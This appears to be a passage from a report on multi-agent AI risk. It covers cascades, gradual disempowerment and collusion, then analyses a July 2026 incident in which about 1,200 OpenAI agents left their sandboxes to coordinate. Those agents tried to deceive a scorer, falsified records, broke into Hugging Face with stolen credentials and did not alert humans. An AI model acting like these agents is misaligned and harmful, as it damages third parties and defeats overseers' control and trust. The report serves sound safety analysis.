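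Critics also worry that rivalry will reduce spending on safety, since a company that stops to test its model may lose customers to one that does not. Hanson answers that a developer who loses control of a system also loses its investment and faces liability and retaliation. But this gives the developer a reason to avoid only the losses it would bear itself, and no company could compensate humanity for a permanent loss of control. A better reply is that companies have less reason to rush if coming second is survivable, though this helps only if their leaders believe it. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein concede that additional projects would make it harder for humanity to agree not to build power-seeking AIs and to find and disable dangerous ones. Competition might also weaken human control without any AI trying to seize power.

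If attack is much easier than defence, one bad AI may be enough to cause a catastrophe. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein explain why attackers can have this advantage in cybersecurity. Suppose a program has many flaws, and the attacker and defender each have the resources to find one. The defender is safe only if both find the same flaw. With a much larger budget, the defender can find and repair nearly all the flaws, and may gain the advantage. Well-behaved AIs could help greatly with this work if people start using them for it early enough.

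Many separate AIs might help much less against an engineered disease, which could spread before anyone had a treatment. *Multipolar AI is Underrated* accepts that AI-enhanced biotechnology could give many actors the means to threaten civilisation. In such cases, each additional AI or user adds another chance of disaster, and the rest may not be able to undo the harm, even if they behave well. The case for many AIs is therefore stronger for threats that defenders can find and fix than for attacks that need to succeed only once.

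### How different the AIs would need to be

The view holds only if no AI can strike decisively before its rivals respond, and if enough of the AIs are willing to side with humans or uphold laws that protect them. Above all, the AIs must differ enough that they do not fail in the same way or collude. AIs that share a blind spot will miss the same sabotage, and AIs that share the saboteur's goal may help to conceal it.

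Diversity also has a drawback. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein point out that different kinds of AI could gain more from trading with one another and would be harder for one attacker to disable, but that people might not be able to align them all by the same method, in which case every additional design would need its own safety work.

Counting developers is a poor way to measure this diversity, because ten companies might all build their products on one supplier's model. A more useful test would hide the same acts of sabotage in work that AIs from different developers review, and record which ones each AI misses. Additional reviewers add real protection if their misses rarely coincide, but little if they nearly always do.

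## The view that control can be lost to many AIs without a leader

Even if rival AIs stop one another from seizing power, people may lose control to the AIs as a group. There are two accounts of how this could happen. In a cascade, many AIs have goals that conflict with human interests, but each behaves well while people can punish it. A crisis then removes that threat, and the AIs misbehave at about the same time without having agreed to. In a drift, no AI tries to take over. Companies and governments hand decisions to AIs to avoid falling behind their rivals, until people can no longer take the decisions back.

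In Bengio and colleagues' terms, a cascade is an active loss of control and a drift is a passive one. The two need different remedies, because if every AI reliably did what its user wanted, none would have a reason to exploit a crisis, but a drift might continue.

### How a cascade could spread without a plan

The AI researcher Paul Christiano described a cascade in *What failure looks like* (2019). It begins with training, which tries out a huge number of ways of behaving and keeps those that score well. An AI that wants influence has a reason to score well, because people give more work and resources to AIs that perform. Training may therefore favour it as much as an AI that wants to do its job. Christiano did not know how often this would happen. It might be common, because many different goals would lead an AI to seek influence and few match the intended one. But training changes an AI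 gradually, so it might learn roughly the right goal before it is clever enough to gain anything by pretending to have it.

Tests may not weed out these influence-seekers. If people give more power to AIs that seem honest, seeming honest becomes the best way to get power. Once AIs can outthink their human inspectors, people will need other AIs to do the inspecting, and those AIs may also seek influence.

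At first, the influence-seekers earn money for their owners and give sensible advice. Now and then one fails badly, as when an automated company disappears with the money. People deal with these small failures, perhaps so well that no medium-sized failure occurs to persuade them to take expensive precautions. Meanwhile, society comes to rely on so many automated systems that it could not recover if a large share of them failed together.

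From then on, the AIs' incentives change. An AI that misbehaves alone loses its position, but one that misbehaves during a general collapse may end up with more power than before. Christiano expected the collapse to come during a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack. In his scenario, a few automated systems fail, which worsens the crisis and pushes other systems further from the conditions they were trained in. Some of these fail by accident, while others take advantage of the confusion. Frightened people also make mistakes. When the crisis is over, powerful influence-seeking AIs are still running, and people probably cannot get rid of them.

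The AIs don't need to exchange messages for this to happen, because they can all watch the same events. Suppose each of 100 AIs will seize whatever it controls once it has seen enough others do so, since every seizure makes punishment less likely. One AI will act as soon as the crisis starts, another after seeing one seizure, another after seeing two, and so on up to 99. All 100 will then act in turn. But if the AI that was waiting for one seizure waits for two instead, the sequence stops after the first. Sociologists use models like this to explain why one crowd riots while a nearly identical crowd does not. If the AIs are all alike, and each is waiting for five seizures, a shock that causes four has no further effect, but a shock that causes five sets off the rest.

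In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) expect a small number of similar models to power many agents if current trends continue. Failures can also pass directly from one agent to another. The paper describes research in which a single doctored image spread harmful instructions through a network of up to a million agents during routine exchanges. The number of steps this took grew only with the logarithm of the number of agents. For example, if the number of infected agents doubled at every step, it would pass a million after twenty steps.

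In a comment on Christiano's essay, the researcher Richard Ngo objected that the most influential AIs would have the most to lose from a catastrophe, so they should police one another. He added that the world might not recover if every national leader launched a coup at once, but this doesn't make it likely. Another commenter, Wei Dai, pointed to China's warlord era, when many military commanders seized power for themselves without strong agreements to bind them. Dai thought that leaders today refrain mainly because a coup would gain them little. Ngo answered that AIs would find it difficult to cause a catastrophe that other AIs opposed if each had about as much power as a company, but fairly easy if each had as much as a country. On this reasoning, a handful of dominant AIs would be more dangerous than thousands of small ones.

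Control might also end without visible destruction. In one of Christiano's examples, military leaders issue an order to their automated forces and it has no effect. They panic and try to respond, but their response depends on the same kind of automated systems.

### From automated managers to the point of no return

Andrew Critch's *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like* (2021) tells several stories in which humanity dies out and no single person or AI is the cause. Critch attributes the extinctions to "robust agent-agnostic processes", which tend to continue whichever agents carry out the steps. A group walking to a restaurant is a harmless example. If one walker stops to look in a shop window, the others keep going and the straggler catches up. Different people may lead at different times, but the group still arrives. It may be easier to keep one person away from the restaurant by changing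 the whole group's mind than by persuading that person alone.

In the main story, the Production Web, competing technology companies sell software that analyses a business and recommends more profitable decisions. Managers find that it can do almost all of their job, including settling disputes among staff. Companies that don't use it fall behind, so it spreads through nearly every industry and sometimes replaces chief executives.

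The most automated companies make deals faster than the others and start trading mainly with one another. Together they cover materials, construction, utilities and robotic manufacturing, so they can operate without anything from outside the group. One of them builds an engineering assistant that can improve the management software. Within a few years, software and robots replace all the human workers at most of these companies, and the workers leave with generous retirement packages.

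Each company is roughly trying to maximize production, but its real objectives are encoded in a large network of numbers that nobody can interpret. Human-run banks are too slow for the companies, so they switch to digital currencies, and regulators lose the paper trail they need for an audit. Because goods are cheap and plentiful, lawyers cannot show harm to consumers, the usual test in antitrust law. Even board members cannot tell whether their companies are serving humanity or just keeping it happy.

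By the time people agree that the companies' objectives threaten human survival, it is too late to stop the companies. Their facilities are everywhere, well defended, and necessary for meeting people's basic needs. The companies no longer have to please anyone, and they gradually use up or destroy farmland, drinking water and oxygen.

Critch then changes who does what. In one version, companies automate engineers before managers. In another, banks automate themselves and governments demand detailed reports on what the companies spend. Some countries relax their rules to attract the companies, and their economies boom. Stricter countries must follow or lose importance, and shutting the companies down would mean a civil war against them and everyone who depends on them. All the versions end the same way because they are driven by the same competition to produce more. The process can also be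 fast, as in Critch's "flash war", where two countries each set up an automatic system to retaliate against an attack and one malfunction starts a war that kills everyone.

It is less clear why companies that ignore human needs should win so completely. Suppose two owners earn the same rate of return, but one reinvests 99% of the income while the other reinvests 95% and spends the rest on people. By the time the first owner's fortune has grown 10,000-fold, the second's has grown about 6,900-fold. Keeping everyone safe and comfortable might cost far less than that difference. Critch's story therefore works only if the companies that ignore human needs have some larger advantage, perhaps because they don't wait for human approval or because they can influence the rules.

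### When institutions no longer need people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) offers a more general explanation of the drift. It argues that economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well because people steer them deliberately, for example by voting and choosing what to buy, and because these institutions need human work and thought to function. This need is easy to overlook because nobody has seen an economy or a state without it. If AIs can do that work, both kinds of influence weaken.

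Consumer spending makes up around 70% of the US economy, and for over a century about 60% of US output has gone to pay for labour. Businesses supply what people want because people have wages to spend. Wages might rise at first as AI makes the remaining human tasks more valuable, but Kulveit and colleagues present a simplified model in which wages collapse before automation is complete. People could therefore be paid more than ever shortly before they lose their bargaining power.

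Governments that live on oil revenue don't need their citizens' taxes, so they tend to be less responsive to the public, and they can buy the loyalty of the elite and the army. AI could put many more governments in this position. It could also replace soldiers and police officers, who can refuse to fire on a crowd. In culture, ideologies that ruined the communities that held them have usually died out with those communities, but an ideology that AIs spread among themselves could outlast the communities it ruined.

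Kulveit and colleagues argue that relying on one of these systems to correct another only shifts the burden. If the economy stopped paying wages and the state redistributed income instead, citizens who once funded the state would depend on it for their income. The state would then gain economic power over them just as it stopped needing them. Companies could meanwhile use their growing wealth to influence laws and public opinion.

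The result might be relative disempowerment, in which people stay rich but have less and less say in what happens, or absolute disempowerment, in which AIs outbid people for land and energy until many people cannot afford basic necessities. Only the absolute form clearly threatens lives, but the relative form could also be a loss of control in this report's strict sense if people had no way to regain their influence.

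Christiano described a similar drift in the other half of his essay. AI is best at pursuing goals that people can measure quickly, and those measures may diverge from what people want. For example, an automated police force might reduce complaints by suppressing them. Kulveit and colleagues add that societies could drift even if every AI followed its instructions correctly.

### Failures that belong to the group

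Developers usually test AI systems one at a time, which can miss problems that appear only when the systems interact. Hammond and colleagues divide these problems into three types.

| Failure | Agents' goals | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Miscoordination | The same | The agents fail to work together although all of them would benefit |
| Conflict | Partly different | The agents reach an outcome that could have been better for some and worse for none |
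| Collusion | Usually competing | The agents cooperate where people want them to compete |

To demonstrate miscoordination, Hammond and colleagues trained one copy of GPT-3.5 to move right for emergency vehicles, as in the United States, and another to move left, following an Indian convention. Because the rules were incompatible, the two copies failed to clear the road in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for copies without the special training. Other researchers tested conflict by having 15 models manage shared resources such as a fishing lake. Even the most advanced kept the resource from collapsing only 54% of the time. These models are now several generations old, so the results are weak evidence about current systems.

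The best evidence of collusion comes from German petrol stations, which began to adopt price-setting algorithms widely in 2017. Researchers found that adoption raised profit margins by 9% in markets with more than one station and by 28% in markets with exactly two. The algorithms had apparently learned that undercutting each other was unprofitable. Customers paid more even though the algorithms had no leader and were much simpler than today's AIs.

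Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to decline as AIs get better at communicating and predicting one another. But greater ability could make conflict and collusion worse, because agents would pursue their own goals more effectively. Collusion could help a cascade by disabling the AIs that people rely on to inspect other AIs. A drift is closer to conflict, since each company or country does what benefits it and all of them end up worse off.

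A group of AIs can also gain abilities that none of its members has. In *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025), Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind argue that artificial general intelligence, an AI able to do any task that people routinely do, might first appear as a "patchwork" of less capable agents. For example, one agent could search for company filings, another could extract the figures and a third could analyse them. Together they would produce a financial report that none could have written alone. A coordinator might assign these jobs, but the agents might also find one another and buy the skills they lack.

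People might not notice when such a patchwork became generally intelligent, because there would be no new model to test. Tomašev and colleagues suggest tracking the hardest tasks that groups of agents can complete, and looking for clusters of agents that keep exchanging large amounts of information. In July 2026, roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents found each other and formed a working group that nobody had designed. A capable group is not necessarily dangerous, but people could badly underestimate what it can do if they only run safety tests on its individual members.

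### Whether people could contain the damage

Unplanned harm may be uneven. Some AIs would probably keep working during a cascade, and people could use them to repair the damage. In the discussion below Christiano's essay, Carl Shulman imagined AIs taking over the United States and China while Japan's AI assistants and robot army stayed under human control. But Shulman expected most partial losses of control to be unstable. People who still had fairly trustworthy AIs would use them to build better ones and undo the harm, while people who could no longer reverse it would go on to lose nearly everything.

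A cascade can therefore be permanent even if it leaves many AIs unaffected, provided that the AIs that gained from it are too strong for the rest to remove. This condition is demanding because it requires influence-seeking AIs to be common, hold important positions, and survive a crisis that also damages the power stations and data centres they run on.

A gradual loss of control would give people more time to resist. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticizes gradual scenarios for including only the feedback that makes matters worse and leaving out protest, political conflict and changes of direction, although people have often resisted new technologies or changed how they were used. People also respond to what they expect. Customers who believe a bank will fail can make it fail by withdrawing their money, and fear of losing control to AI could similarly cause an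 upheaval long before any AI was capable of taking control.

This criticism of how the scenarios treat politics is fair, and it makes a smooth loss of human power seem less likely, but it doesn't show that resistance would succeed. Kulveit and colleagues discuss why people might fail to coordinate, and Christiano expected some states to slow down and then fall behind economically and militarily. Resistance would be most effective before people depended on the AIs for food and security, but that is also when the benefits would be most obvious and the harm hardest to prove.

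Another reason for optimism is Hanson's argument that the methods people use to control firms should also work on AIs. Governments could tax automated companies, break up monopolies and make owners liable for damage. Thomas Krendl Gilbert, who contributed to Critch's concept, recommends looking at the structure of the whole market, including its monopolies, regulation and unions, rather than at particular firms. This suggests that ordinary economic policy could do much to keep AIs under control.

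Regulating AIs would be harder in at least two ways. First, *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025) points out that AIs can make thousands of decisions in an instant, so people often could not supervise them live and would need to set limits in advance, such as circuit breakers. Second, Christiano noted in the talk *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover* that AIs may know far more about their fields than any person, and that even learning a field well enough to apply AI to it may become automated. Regulators would then have no human experts to ask.

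They could ask AIs instead. This might fail in a cascade because the advisers could be influence-seekers too. In a drift, the advisers might be honest, and a company's board could ask them whether its business would still serve people in ten years. But a truthful warning is of limited use to a company that would go bankrupt if it acted on it alone. Kulveit and colleagues see limits on AI's influence mainly as stopgaps, because the more profit a rule costs, the more reason companies have to evade it and countries have not to adopt it. Regulation has the best chance if the major economies act together, as they have sometimes done with dangerous weapons.

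### Telling a cascade from a drift

Both accounts predict rising dependence on AI, so seeing it rise would not show which account is right. A drift could also create the conditions for a cascade by putting AIs in charge of systems that people cannot do without.

The accounts differ most clearly on how AIs would behave when nobody can punish them. Researchers could test this by placing AIs from several developers, one at a time, in simulated emergencies where oversight appears to have broken down for good. The cascade account would gain support if AIs that had previously behaved well began to take money, computers or passwords they did not need for their tasks. It would be especially worrying if they did so at the same point without any contact with each other. If they kept following instructions, a cascade would look less likely, though an AI might behave well only because it recognized the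 test.

Evidence of a gradual loss of control would come from institutions. Kulveit and colleagues propose measuring how many major corporate decisions AIs make, how much AIs spend without supervision, how much they contribute to writing laws, and whether democratic processes still affect outcomes. In a gradual loss of control, human influence would fall steadily while the AIs continued to follow instructions.

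People could also try taking decisions back from AIs. Suppose a government ordered its tax office or a bank to return some decisions to human staff for a month. If the AIs hid information or sabotaged the change, their goals would be the problem, as in a cascade. If the AIs cooperated but managers abandoned the trial because they could not tolerate the delays or no longer had staff who knew the job, the institution would already be drifting.

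## The July 2026 incident in which 1,200 OpenAI agents organized themselves

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its models' hacking abilities when about 1,200 agents that it had meant to keep apart found a way to write to one another. About 700 of them then broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. No human had told them to cooperate, and they began without a leader. The incident was not a loss of control in the sense used so far, because OpenAI had shut down the main model by the end of the month. It is still the best-documented case of AIs organizing themselves in ways their overseers did not intend.

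Most of the evidence comes from two reports published on 26 August. One is OpenAI's own technical report. The other is by Wijk and two colleagues, who spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' messages and reasoning. Two of the three work for METR, which tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, and the third is chief scientist of Redwood Research, which studies how to keep AIs under control.

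### How isolated agents found one another

The test, called ExploitGym, has 898 tasks. In each one, an agent receives a program with a known security flaw and must use that flaw to retrieve a secret string, the flag. ExploitGym's creators estimate that in 30 to 40% of the programs, the flaw gives no way to reach the flag, which makes the task impossible. OpenAI found 198 tasks that none of its models had ever solved.

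From 7 July, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on these tasks, each in its own sandbox, a virtual computer cut off from the internet and from other agents. The company had switched off some of its usual safeguards to measure the models' full abilities, and let many of the agents run for days.

All the agents could fetch software from the same internal storage system. Agents with impossible tasks searched it for ways to cheat and noticed traces of other agents doing the same. Late on 8 July, an agent that called itself PHASEONE10841 asked for ideas by writing its request into the name of a folder that others could see. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. PHASEONE10841 did not realize that it had started the exchange and thought that many agents had discovered messaging at the same moment. By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages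 and files.

Other agents had opened a different board about five hours before the founder opened its own, and the founder did not know about them. OpenAI's models had been leaving one another notes during training since May, until the company rebuilt the storage system and unintentionally wiped the notes. Within three days of the rebuild, agents were exchanging messages again. This looks more like a shared habit than one agent's idea. OpenAI notes that it had trained the main model while the earlier board existed, so the model's copies may have started out inclined to look for one.

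| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12 May | During training, an agent leaves a note in shared storage asking others for a missing file |
| 6 July | OpenAI rebuilds the storage system after an outage, which wipes the notes |
| 7 July | OpenAI restarts its hacking tests |
| 8 July | A stuck agent starts the main message board |
| 9 July | The founder passes its notes to a second agent, which begins assigning work |
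| 10 July | An agent finds working Hugging Face credentials and posts them on the board |
| 11 July | Hundreds of agents join the attack on Hugging Face |
| 12 July | Many agents, including the attack's coordinators, stop at about 01:30 |
| 13 July | Hugging Face locks out the agents that remain |
| 19 July | Agents gain control of an OpenAI research cluster, and an alert prompts an investigation |
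| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the Hugging Face attack |

About 95% of the agents involved in the attack were copies of one internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. Nearly all the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on sale.

These agents were not typical of the tens of thousands that OpenAI launched. The 22% of tasks that no model had ever solved made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the board. Anderson points out in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* that an agent was unlikely to find the board unless it was already exploring ways to cheat, so the group was probably more willing from the start to break rules than the average agent.

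### A scorer that did not exist

Within hours of the first message, agents on the board had worked out how to calculate the correct flag for any task. They could have submitted it and received full marks, because OpenAI's version of the test did not check how they had obtained it. However, they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and concluded that an automated scorer would check the record of their actions and reject any flag obtained this way.

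The agents spent the following days trying to deceive this imaginary scorer. They called an agent "poisoned" if it had already seen its flag, because they expected the scorer to find the evidence and fail that agent. In one large project, agents looked for ways to falsify the records, and about 7% of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues examined contained some small-scale falsification. Agents broke into Hugging Face mainly because they hoped to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) observes that all this effort did not improve their scores.

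### How some agents came to direct others

About ten hours after the board began, an agent arrived with the same task as the founder and a much larger compute budget. It asked for the founder's notes. The founder decided that the newcomer could take over its research and sent it a file of findings and unfinished projects.

This successor thought that the agents were duplicating too much of each other's work, so it sent out hundreds of assignments, most of them aimed at making a cheat look legitimate to the scorer. It sent about 10% of all the assignments on the board while it was active, though its share fell from about 20% on 9 July to about 5% by 11 July as other coordinators became busier. Agents that accepted its assignments often passed parts of them on. Wijk and colleagues traced the work of 30 randomly chosen agents and found that 9 had received an assignment that led back to the successor.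 Because the sample was small, the true share could easily be anywhere from about 17% to 48%.

The successor therefore directed other agents, but most assignments did not come from it. It could not punish agents that ignored it, and its authority seems to have come from its large budget, the notes it had inherited and other agents' willingness to follow it.

A project to study the scorer gives some idea of what the successor contributed. Agents normally stopped running once they submitted an answer, so they never saw the scorer at work. One of these agents, known as 49903, suggested leaving behind a small program that would report to the board afterwards. Several of its peers tried this within hours. Some set off false alarms and apologized, and a few had limited success, but without a director the group lost interest. The successor later read their reports, put other agents in charge of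 the project and told them to recruit volunteers that were running out of budget. After a day of failures, a dozen or more agents helped to prepare one volunteer, whose program sent back part of the command that ran the scorer.

The successor did less well with another problem. The agents' virtual computers sometimes reset without warning. The successor assigned an agent to find out why, but that agent made little progress, and two large waves of resets surprised the group.

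The successor did not lead the attack on Hugging Face either. Agents that had something useful for the work directed it instead. The founder had suggested looking for credentials, and an agent called 38148c found them and later made the first breakthrough. On the afternoon of 11 July, an agent called JAN183411 gained control of a Hugging Face server and quickly became one of the main coordinators. It and others sorted agents into "lanes" with different jobs. The successor sent some assignments, hoping that Hugging Face's systems were connected to the programs in the test, and seems to have lost interest when nobody found a connection.

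In Kim and colleagues' terms, the group was a hybrid, with directors and many direct links between workers. Wijk and colleagues sorted most of the messages by type. About 37,000 shared information or ideas, 19,000 were questions or requests, and fewer than 4,000 were labelled as coordination, such as claims of ownership and orders to wait. The last figure is probably too low, because they classified each message by how it began, and the successor wrote at least one of its assignments as a reply. Even so, the agents seem to have used far more messages to exchange information than to give orders.

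### The rules the agents made

The agents soon needed ways to avoid damaging one another's work. They used HOLD to ask others to wait, VETO to block a proposal and STOP to halt an activity, and they named an "owner" for some shared things. They probably learned these conventions from descriptions of human workplaces in their training data, since the words are common in engineering.

The rules sometimes worked well. In one team, a file that other agents needed disappeared, and the agent that owned it stopped answering. A teammate had a spare copy but hesitated to install it, because only the owner was supposed to make changes. It recalled that an earlier agent had waited and then acted, so it announced a countdown and installed the copy when no one vetoed the plan. The owner later returned and thanked it.

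In another case, an agent proposed something riskier, allowed only about 40 seconds for a veto, and went ahead when nobody replied in time. Another agent found that someone had changed its files despite its HOLD, and suspected a reckless or malicious colleague. During the attack, one agent complained on the board that another was blocking its work and ignoring requests to pause.

Orders could also override an agent's doubts. OpenAI describes an agent that wanted to run code on Hugging Face's systems but reasoned that it should not cause unauthorized harm to real infrastructure, and paused. Another agent then wrote "GO" and gave it six minutes to act.

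Anyone could post under any name, and on 13 July an agent admitted that it had accidentally impersonated another agent and triggered an action. An agent called CDA23 responded by signing its messages with a cryptographic key, which let readers check that later messages came from whoever had first claimed the name. By the end of that day, at least 19 agents had posted keys and sent 429 signed messages. However, readers could not tell from a signature whether an order was sensible, and at least one agent acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

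New rules usually spread by imitation. Agents adopted personal mailboxes, for example, without any director ordering it. On 9 July, one agent set up a mailbox on the board, but nobody ever used it. Five hours later, another agent, apparently independently, set one up because the board had become too crowded, and its correspondents replied. When a third agent opened a mailbox, a fourth saw it and copied the design within minutes.

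### Why agents joined the attack

On 11 July, after 38148c's breakthrough, the share of agents on the board taking part in the attack rose rapidly from about 20%. More than 90% of the 533 agents active on the board during this period joined the attack, though some may have done so only briefly. By early 12 July, the agents had gained extensive access to Hugging Face's systems and copied some private data.

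Wijk and colleagues had AI analysts examine the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. An agent could have several motives.

| Motive for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Learning about the scorer or gaining access to it | 97 |
| Finding solutions or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Obtaining shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Exploring in case something useful turned up | 44 |
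| Following an assignment or a division of labour | 25 |
| Resetting the program the agent had to attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents or strengthening the group | 21 |

The investigators did not have time to check these labels in detail, so small differences mean little. But only a quarter of the agents mentioned an assignment or a division of labour. If that share is roughly right, most agents joined because they thought the attack might be useful, and they would probably have joined with or without a commander.

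### Sacrifice and dissent

Some of the group's experiments could end an agent's run or ruin its chance of passing its own task. The successor assigned recruiters to find volunteers among agents with little budget left. One coordinator told a volunteer to proceed only if it accepted "permadeath". Another agent promised to take part in an experiment and then tried to put it off for two hours. A third agent reminded it that it was already poisoned and said the result would save hundreds. The reluctant agent reasoned that its instinct was to hold on to its remaining budget, but that fairness required it to keep its promise. It appears to have gone ahead.

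These agents often sacrificed little by helping the others, because many believed they were going to fail anyway. Some held back when they had more to lose. The agent that had invented the reporting program for the scorer prepared a more ambitious version for its own run, but deleted it minutes before submitting because it decided the program might spoil its result. But some agents also helped with no prospect of getting anything in return, and the investigators noticed none that used the work of others without contributing.

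Agents generally understood that the attack was outside their task, but very few acted on this. Wijk and colleagues describe one that declined to take part because it judged the activity on Hugging Face malicious. Another kept using stolen credentials but decided not to restart or delete Hugging Face's servers because that might do serious harm.

One ethical objection did change what another agent did. An agent that had gained access to an email account considered writing to a researcher to ask for a private dataset, and it asked the board for consent or a veto. A second agent vetoed the plan as social engineering (manipulating people to gain access), and the first agent obeyed. According to the first agent's reasoning, the veto came from 38148c, which had found the stolen credentials and had not objected to breaking into a company's computers.

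A search of all the transcripts found between three and six agents that considered alerting humans, but none did. Some thought reporting was not their job, while others saw no way to reach a person and did not look for one. A few took their concerns to the message board instead. One agent that found an exposed private key called on the board to contain the leak. The agents had begun to treat the group as the authority they should report problems to.

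### What happened when the coordinators disappeared

At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents on the board stopped running at the same time. All eleven agents identified as the most important coordinators of the attack had stopped by early that morning. Wijk and colleagues do not know why, but they suspect that an outside process ended the runs, since the agents had not mentioned a shared deadline.

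Activity then fell sharply, and the attack had lost most of its force by the time Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on 13 July. The evidence does not show whether the group could have functioned without its coordinators, because it lost many ordinary members along with them. The attack had also produced nothing useful about the scorer, which gave the remaining agents less reason to continue. Measuring the effect of losing the coordinators would have required stopping only those eleven agents.

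The survivors remained partly organized. Some were still taking data from Hugging Face on 12 July. The next day, CDA23 became an important coordinator, and agents gained administrator access to OpenAI's storage system. Others found that their stolen credentials no longer worked. One assumed the service was overloaded and decided to wait, while another told others on the board to stop trying the credential.

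The board also outlasted the agents that built it, and a later set of agents rediscovered it and adopted the practice of signing messages. On 19 July, according to OpenAI, agents running a different internal model used keys and code that earlier agents had left in storage to regain administrator access. Semafor's *OpenAI hack shows emergent AI risks* (2026) describes two later generations of agents taking over the work. They could read what the group had left behind, so they did not need to meet a former leader.

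### Why OpenAI thinks it happened

OpenAI identifies four behaviours that contributed to the incident: cheating to earn a better score, persisting with tasks that seemed impossible, communicating without permission, and adopting goals from other agents. It attributes much of this behaviour to training.

OpenAI trains some models to divide work among several agents, which exchange messages through an approved tool. It believes the models generalized from this and learned to look for collaborators even without the tool. In rare cases during training, agents improvised their own channels and did better as a result, so training reinforced the habit. When OpenAI reviewed one training run, it found that the overall rate of unauthorized communication had stayed about the same, but serious cases, such as sharing data, had risen sharply.

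Training also rewarded workarounds. OpenAI asked one agent to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. The agent found a flaw in the testing system, copied the original and received a high reward. This kind of cheating became more common during the training runs that contributed to the main model.

The company had also trained this model to be highly persistent. Agents that could reason for longer were more likely to take part in the message board, probably because they had time to run out of permitted methods and look for others. They had no good way to report in ExploitGym that a task was impossible.

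This explanation is plausible, but it rests mostly on a review of past records. OpenAI has not reported training a similar model without the collaboration tool to see whether it would still look for a message board. The models' tendency to break into infrastructure also clearly depended on the setting. In preliminary tests after the incident, the instructions and software from OpenAI's coding product reduced this tendency to less than 1% of its earlier level.

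Haldar's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Hack* goes further and calls the incident more a systems problem than an alignment problem. There is a good case for this, since the agents could not have met without shared storage and might not have looked for help if their tasks had been possible. But many people work on faulty systems without breaking into another company, so the model's tendencies also mattered. Better isolation would have prevented this attack without removing those tendencies, which came from training that rewarded workarounds.

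### How far the record can be trusted

The basic numbers are fairly reliable. Wijk and colleagues had a copy of the main message board and about 1,300 transcripts, which they estimate captured a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board between 7 and 13 July. Claims about what the agents wanted or how well they were organized are less certain.

The transcripts were far too long for the three investigators to read, so they gave most of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack. These AI analysts made errors that went unnoticed for some time. They also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent they were studying, and one described a dishonest act without making its dishonesty clear. Wijk and colleagues warn that the analysts might have made the agents look more honest, more impressive or better coordinated than they were. The investigators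 saw no sign that the analysts had lied, but are not confident that they would have noticed.

The investigators could not question the main model, which OpenAI had locked away. OpenAI chose the period they would study, and the two sides agreed on seven questions, six of which closely matched ones the investigators had proposed in an earlier post. OpenAI could remove confidential details from the report, but the investigators say they noted anything it withheld that was important to their conclusions. They did not examine whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances, the most important question for loss of control.

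### What each of the three views can claim

People who fear that copies of a model will act as one can point to how quickly agents with no prior contact began working together. Agents often understood messages that looked too brief to make sense, perhaps because they were copies of the same model working on similar tasks. Clark (2026), a co-founder of Anthropic, sees a culture of cooperation in the incident that let the agents function as a swarm. He worries in *Import AI 471* that AIs coordinate both better and much faster than humans. Almost no agents blew the whistle on others, which also fits the view that copies act as one, since regular reports of one another's misconduct would have been strong evidence against it.

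However, the agents had little to compete for. Copies that each want a high score are rivals only if one can gain at another's expense, and here a cheat that worked for one would have worked for all. When they had to share something they could not all use at once, such as access to a compromised server, they got in one another's way and argued. The incident shows that copies cooperate readily when their interests coincide, but it is much weaker evidence of what they would do if their interests clashed.

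The 1,200 agents did almost nothing to restrain one another, which is a problem for the view that separate AIs will hold one another back. Defenders of this view can fairly reply that these were not separate AIs in the sense they mean, because one company had trained both models and nearly all the agents were copies of one of them. Hugging Face, an independent company protecting its own systems, cut off the attack six days before the alert that led OpenAI to investigate. But it acted only after the agents had been inside its systems for about two days, which would be too late against a faster or more destructive attack.

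The way the group formed is the incident's best support for the third view, that control can be lost to AIs without a leader. Impossible tasks led many agents to search in the same place, and each newcomer made the board more useful to the next. One agent reasoned that the attack was outside its task but that it should continue because the task was impossible and "peers doing it". This resembles Christiano's cascade, in which misbehaviour by some AIs encourages others, except that the agents sent each other tens of thousands of messages and no crisis had removed the threat of punishment. The incident offers little support for the drift account, because nobody had gradually handed these agents any decisions.

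Anderson points out a danger between the first and third views. An AI with no hidden long-term goal may still misbehave in a particular situation, and if its copies face the same situation, they may all misbehave together. Anderson considers this less risky than a group of schemers that secretly share a goal and wait for their chance, but thinks AI developers underestimate it.

Of the five arrangements set out at the beginning, the group most resembled loosely coordinated copies of one model. Directors emerged for particular projects and could disappear overnight.

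### A swarm or a tribe

Many of the agents called themselves a swarm, but Morris (2026) argues in *I study tribal psychology and build AI agents for my business students* that they behaved more like a tribe. Members of a swarm react to their neighbours, as birds do in a flock. A swarm has no leader whose removal would stop it, but a few misleading members can send the rest in the wrong direction. Human tribes also build up shared knowledge. People copy their peers' habits, imitate those with prestige, make sacrifices for the group and maintain institutions that outlast individuals. Morris finds most of this in the agents' commands, sacrifices and system of signatures, and considers tribes a more powerful form of collective intelligence than swarms.

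The spread of mailboxes, the founder's notes, and JAN183411's rise after its breakthrough all support this comparison. If Morris is right, removing a few leaders would do limited harm to such a group, because its knowledge survives in shared records. But the agents kept some of a swarm's weaknesses. They followed instructions from names that anyone could use, and at least one trusted a signature it had not checked. The human comparison is also limited because the main group worked together for only about four days and its members already knew from their training how human organizations work.

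### Why wanting to pass a test is weaker than wanting power

The agents shared the goal of passing a test. This goal was enough to make hundreds of them break into a company, but it united them much less strongly than a shared goal of gaining power would have.

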